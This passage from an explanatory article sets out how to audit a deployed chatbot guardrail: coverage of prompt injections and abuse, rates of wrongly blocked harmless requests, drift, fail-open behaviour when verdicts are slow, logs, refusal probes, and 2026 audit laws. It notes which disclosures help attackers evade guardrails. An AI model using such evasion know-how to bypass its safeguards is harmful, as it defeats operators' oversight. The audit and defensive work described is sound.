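Setting the rules first stops the auditor from sorting awkward cases in whichever direction suits the emerging conclusion.

### Which categories does it cover?

The auditor now writes 40 new prompts for each category that the shop claims to cover.

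| Category | Guardrail | Model | Undecided | Answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Medical questions | 36 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Prompt injections | 22 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Abusive language | 0 | 31 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 7 | 13 |

Four of the seven undecided refusals contain the fixed sentence but took more than five seconds. The other three are short apologies that either component could have sent. The guardrail therefore produced between 54 and 61 percent of the 107 refusals, depending on how many of those seven it sent.

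The last category contradicts the shop's claim. The assistant refused 33 of the 40 abusive messages, but the auditor can't attribute any of those refusals to the guardrail. Even if both undecided refusals were blocks, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that the guardrail catches fewer than about 15 percent of messages like these. The model itself produces nearly all the refusals, so changing the model could remove the protection even if the guardrail stayed the same.

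An average over categories would hide differences in how well a guardrail catches each one. *Persona Guardrail* reports such differences for a guardrail that Uber built for its customer-facing agents. A baseline version given only a general description of the agent caught 92.6 percent of attacks but 57.3 percent of out-of-domain requests (those outside the agent's job). A version given only a list of forbidden requests caught 87.2 percent of attacks but 14.5 percent of out-of-domain requests. An auditor who tested the second version only with attacks would have thought it nearly as good as the first.

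The result for each category also applies only to prompts like the ones the auditor sent. An auditor who sent forty blunt insults would learn little about how the guardrail handles sarcasm or abuse in another language.

### How often does it stop harmless requests?

To answer this question, the auditor needs harmless requests that resemble what customers ask. The shop supplies 300 past messages with personal details removed. The auditor confirms that each message is harmless before sending it, and the guardrail blocks none of them.

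Zero blocks in 300 doesn't mean a rate of zero. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing no blocks:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

If an auditor sends 300 harmless requests and the guardrail blocks none, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that it wrongly blocks fewer than about 1 percent of such requests. When there are no blocks, this upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of requests. If the guardrail had blocked one of the 300, the bound would be about 1.6 percent. A bound of 0.1 percent would require about 3,000 requests with no blocks.

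Wrongly blocking just under 1 percent of harmless requests could still affect many people. If the assistant receives 50,000 harmless requests a month, it could be blocking almost 500 of them.

The auditor also suspects that the guardrail reacts to medical words, and writes 100 harmless questions that mention health for ordinary reasons, such as which chair suits someone with back pain. The guardrail blocks 14 of them (95 percent confidence interval about 8 to 22 percent). The pooled rate for the two samples, 14 blocks in 400 or 3.5 percent, would not estimate the rate in real traffic, because a quarter of the pooled requests are health questions the auditor wrote. If 2 percent of the shop's customers ask questions like these, they would add about 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate of wrongful blocks, or 140 blocked requests a month. An increase that small is consistent with finding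 no wrongful blocks in the first 300 requests.

The measured rate of wrongful blocks also depends on which messages the auditor counts as legitimate. The most accurate version of the guardrail in *Persona Guardrail* blocked 36 of 1,004 legitimate messages, or 3.6 percent. It also blocked 92 percent of messages that combined a legitimate request with a forbidden one. Counting these mixed messages as legitimate raised the rate of wrongful blocks to 17.1 percent, while counting them as forbidden left it at 3.6 percent. The guardrail's decisions were the same in both cases, so an auditor should settle the definition before the test and publish it with the result.

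A single guardrail's error rates can also vary between uses. In the same tests, it wrongly blocked 0.8 percent of legitimate messages for a travel agent and 6.4 percent for a banking agent.

The sample should include long messages too. According to the paper, Uber's guardrail wrongly blocks fewer than 1 percent of legitimate requests in production, but it rejects 2.1 percent of prompts solely because they are too long. An auditor who sampled only short messages would miss these length rejections, which may be the larger problem for honest users.

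### Has it changed since the last test?

The auditor plans to return in three months and wants to be able to detect a fall in the block rate for medical questions from 90 to 80 percent. The number of prompts needed in each round is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall if it happens. The terms in the second bracket measure how much each round's results vary by chance.

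So the auditor needs about 200 prompts per round. With the 40 from the coverage test, the auditor would have only about a 24 percent chance of detecting the same fall. Smaller changes take many more prompts to detect, nearly 700 per round for a fall from 90 to 85 percent.

In the first round, the guardrail blocks 180 of 200 medical questions. Three months later, it blocks 162 of 200, a fall of 9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 2 to 16, p-value about 0.01).

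The auditor sent the same 200 questions both times, which allows a more sensitive comparison. The guardrail had stopped blocking 24 of them and started blocking 6 others. If nothing had changed, a question would be as likely to switch one way as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur by chance in about one in 700 audits. However, the shop could tune its guardrail to questions that are reused. Uber avoids a similar problem in development by validating each change on different examples from the ones that prompted it. The auditor could likewise add new questions, written in the same way, to each round.

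A round that finds no significant difference may still have missed a real change. With 40 prompts, the auditor would get that result about three times in four even after a fall to 80 percent. It is better to report the confidence interval, which shows how large a change the test could have missed.

Hackett and Garraghan recommend repeating tests whenever the model, prompts, guardrail or application workflow changes. An auditor who checks weekly instead of quarterly would need a sequential test, such as Richter and colleagues' betting method, to keep false alarms from accumulating.

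### Does it still act when a component fails?

The auditor can seldom answer this question with ordinary tests because the guardrail is usually working during them. The auditor therefore uses the separate copy of the assistant and asks the shop's engineers to break its guardrail. The auditor picks 20 medical questions, each of which the guardrail blocked on all ten attempts.

First the engineers switch the guardrail off completely. All 20 questions return an error, because the assistant rejects any request it can't check. This is called failing closed. Then they switch the guardrail back on but delay its verdicts by three seconds. The assistant waits only two seconds before sending each question to the model without a verdict, so all 20 get an answer. This is called failing open, and Azure's 2024 service did the same.

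An auditor who had tried only the first fault would have reported that the system was safe. Slow verdicts are also a realistic fault. When Uber tested its guardrail on a single processor, the slowest 1 percent of checks took at least 77 milliseconds at 5 requests a second and at least 104 milliseconds at 50. An application that stopped waiting after 100 milliseconds would have abandoned more than one check in a hundred at the higher load. Uber's system sends requests only to healthy copies of the guardrail, so if one copy fails, the others keep working, but they have more requests to handle and may become slower.

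The results from the shop's test copy apply to the live assistant only if both have the same settings, including the two-second limit, so the auditor compares their configuration files. The auditor can also send the live assistant a question that reliably triggers the guardrail every hour. If the assistant answers, the guardrail may have failed. This would catch a long outage, but a 20-minute outage would have only a one-in-three chance of coinciding with a check.

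### What logs add

An auditor with the guardrail's logs can look up many of the decisions that they could otherwise only infer from behaviour. *Persona Guardrail* records its decision for every interaction it processes, along with the agent involved, the boundary it evaluated, the policy version, how long the check took and the final outcome. Uber also monitors the rates of allowed and blocked requests for each agent, and how often prompts exceed the length limit.

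Similar logs from the furniture shop would show whether the guardrail produced the seven undecided refusals. Suppose they show that it blocked finished answers in the four slow cases and allowed the three requests that ended in short apologies. The guardrail would then have produced 62 of the 107 refusals, or 58 percent, and none of the refusals to abusive messages.

The logs might also show why the block rate fell. If the shop switched to a new policy version two weeks before the second round, that version is a likely cause. The auditor can check this by running the 200 questions through both versions on the test copy.

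The shop keeps the logs, so the auditor should check them too. The auditor knows when each test request went out and what reply came back, so a missing or contradictory entry would be easy to spot. The auditor should also compare the guardrail's log with the application's count of requests. If the application handled 50,000 requests in a month and the guardrail logged 49,600 decisions, 400 requests may have gone through unchecked. Those requests wouldn't appear in the guardrail's log, which contains only what the guardrail processed.

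Logs don't show whether the decisions were right. If a guardrail blocks 5 percent of requests, the logged rate is the same whether it was right every time or wrong every time. A rise in the rate could come from a stricter policy or a wave of attacks. The Uber team warns that rates of allowed and blocked requests are not estimates of error rates. To estimate error rates, someone has to establish which requests the guardrail should have blocked.

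The warning also applies to comparisons between policies. Before Uber adopts a new policy, it runs the policy in shadow mode, evaluating a sample of live traffic without affecting what users see. Engineers look for cases where the new policy disagrees with the active one.

Suppose that both policies evaluate 10,000 requests, with these invented results:

| | Active policy allows | Active policy blocks |
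|---|---:|---:|
| Shadow policy allows | 9,250 | 50 |
| Shadow policy blocks | 250 | 450 |

The shadow policy would block 700 requests instead of 500. The 200 extra blocks could mean it catches more attacks or stops more honest customers, and the counts alone don't show which. Reviewers could read the 300 requests on which the policies disagree to find out which policy handles those better. But the policies may also be wrong about some of the 9,250 requests they both allow or the 450 they both block.

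In Uber's procedure for estimating a guardrail's errors, a stronger language model reads an interaction and the agent's rules, without being told the guardrail's decision, and judges whether the rules permit the interaction. Independent reviewers then check the cases where this judge and the guardrail disagree. They also check a sample of the cases where the two agree, because both are language models and may make the same mistakes.

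Privacy limits what an auditor can do with old records. Uber's routine metrics leave out the text of prompts and replies, and the company keeps only a redacted or shortened sample of that text for a limited time. An auditor who arrives a year later could count blocks but might not be able to judge whether they were correct. It would help to agree at the start of the year that reviewers will label a random sample while the text still exists.

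### What the model's internal state adds

An operator that holds the model's weights can also look for signs of refusal inside the model. As the model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the model is about to refuse. It can do this before the model writes a word.

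Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes to predict a model's behaviour from its activations on the prompt alone, and let them make a prediction only when they were confident. On a collection of malicious and harmless prompts, the probes made predictions for 83 percent, and more than 90 percent of those predictions matched what the model went on to do. The researchers had instructed the model to refuse malicious requests, which may have made its behaviour easier to predict. On two sets that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions, the probes made predictions for only about 15 and 44 percent of questions.

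A model may also refuse because it doesn't know the answer, and a probe for one kind of refusal may miss the other. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds in six models. The researchers wrote 213 groups of closely matched prompts and read the activations at the last token of each prompt. Probes separated prompts that the models refused for safety reasons from similar harmless ones with 82 to 86 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. For knowledge refusals, the accuracy was 95 to 96 percent. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was right only 58 to 63 percent of the time on safety refusals, so an operator should train its probe on the kind of refusal it wants to count. Accuracy on everyday traffic could be lower, because the researchers kept only prompts on which all six models behaved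 as intended.

The probabilities that a model assigns to its first few words can also help identify harmful replies. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities of words typical of refusing with those of words typical of complying. Over the first five tokens, this comparison separated harmful replies from the rest with a score of 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method needs the probabilities of specific words, so the short list of top candidates that a service normally returns isn't enough.

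All three studies measured the model's own tendency to refuse, so none of these methods can detect an external guardrail directly. If a guardrail blocks the input, the model never processes the request and there are no activations to read. A guardrail that blocks the output may leave activations from a model that was complying with the request.

If the probe confidently predicts that the model will answer but the user receives a refusal, a guardrail probably intervened. The operator can usually confirm this in its logs, so the probe is mainly useful for checking that those logs are complete. The operator could also run previously blocked requests through the model and use the probe to estimate how many the model itself would have refused. Letting the model respond in a private test would be more reliable, but the probe takes less compute and produces no harmful text.

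The contrast breaks down under soft gating, because the guardrail's advice may itself push the model's activations towards refusal.

### What goes in the report

The furniture shop's auditor could now report the following findings. The last column lists conclusions that a reader might wrongly draw from the same results.

| Question | Finding | Claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | A guardrail blocked requests on the live assistant during the tests | The guardrail checks every request |
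| Coverage | It blocked 90 percent of the medical questions and none of the abusive messages | It protects staff from abuse, since the assistant refused 33 of 40 abusive messages |
| Harmless requests | With 95 percent confidence, it wrongly blocks fewer than about 1 percent of ordinary requests, but it blocked 14 of 100 product questions that mention health | It never blocks honest customers |
| Change | It blocked 9 percentage points fewer of the same medical questions after three months | The shop weakened it deliberately |
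| Failure | On the test copy, it failed closed when switched off and open when slow | It is safe because it passed the first test |

The findings on coverage and failure are probably the most useful to the shop, because it can fix both problems. It could add a rule for abusive language and make the assistant reject any request that the guardrail hasn't checked in time.

The same evidence can help someone evade the guardrail, since it shows which component stopped a request and which topics that component misses. Auditors limit this risk by getting written authorisation before any test and restricting who receives the details. The shop's public report could give the categories, rates and sample sizes, while the fingerprint, the test prompts and the two-second limit go only to the people who will fix the problems.

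Experiments at Uber suggest that the word-for-word list of requests a guardrail permits deserves the most protection. The researchers gave automated attackers different amounts of information about the guardrail, and this list helped them most. Once attackers knew that a guardrail was there, knowing the exact model behind it gave them no further advantage. Even when attackers had the list, the guardrail blocked more than 85 percent of attacks by the most capable model. Uber published the name of the guardrail's model but withheld the exact prompt it uses in production, partly for security reasons.

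### Do the new audit laws require these tests?

Illinois and California both passed laws on AI audits in 2026, and neither text explicitly requires anyone to test a guardrail as deployed.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the state's AI safety law, on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, large developers of frontier models must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). These frameworks are developers' written accounts of how they manage catastrophic risks.

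The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before the governor's signature, requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches several matters, including the use of third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations of catastrophic risks". A guardrail against help with biological weapons could be one of those mitigations. But the annual audit checks whether the developer has complied with the section, and the text doesn't prescribe a test of the live system. If a developer committed to such tests in its framework, the auditor would presumably have to check that they took place. If it didn't, it might pass the audit without anyone sending a prompt to its deployed guardrail.

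The audit would still give the auditor far more than black-box access. The same text entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer can restrict note-taking and copying or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days but may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Such redaction is a legal form of the restricted reporting that the furniture shop's auditor used.

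The furniture shop is far from being covered by the Illinois audit duty, which applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The relevant risks are of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Under California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September, anyone who conducts a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 must be registered with the state. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary for compliance with state law. The law doesn't itself require any company to be audited. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum quoted in MLex (2026), sees California's legislation as a first step towards infrastructure for later audit requirements.

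AB 1405 sets a useful standard for honesty about evidence by requiring an auditor's report to describe the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. It would cover the furniture shop's audit only if some state law made the guardrail necessary. If one did, the auditor would have to disclose, for example, that the failure tests used a copy of the assistant rather than the live one.
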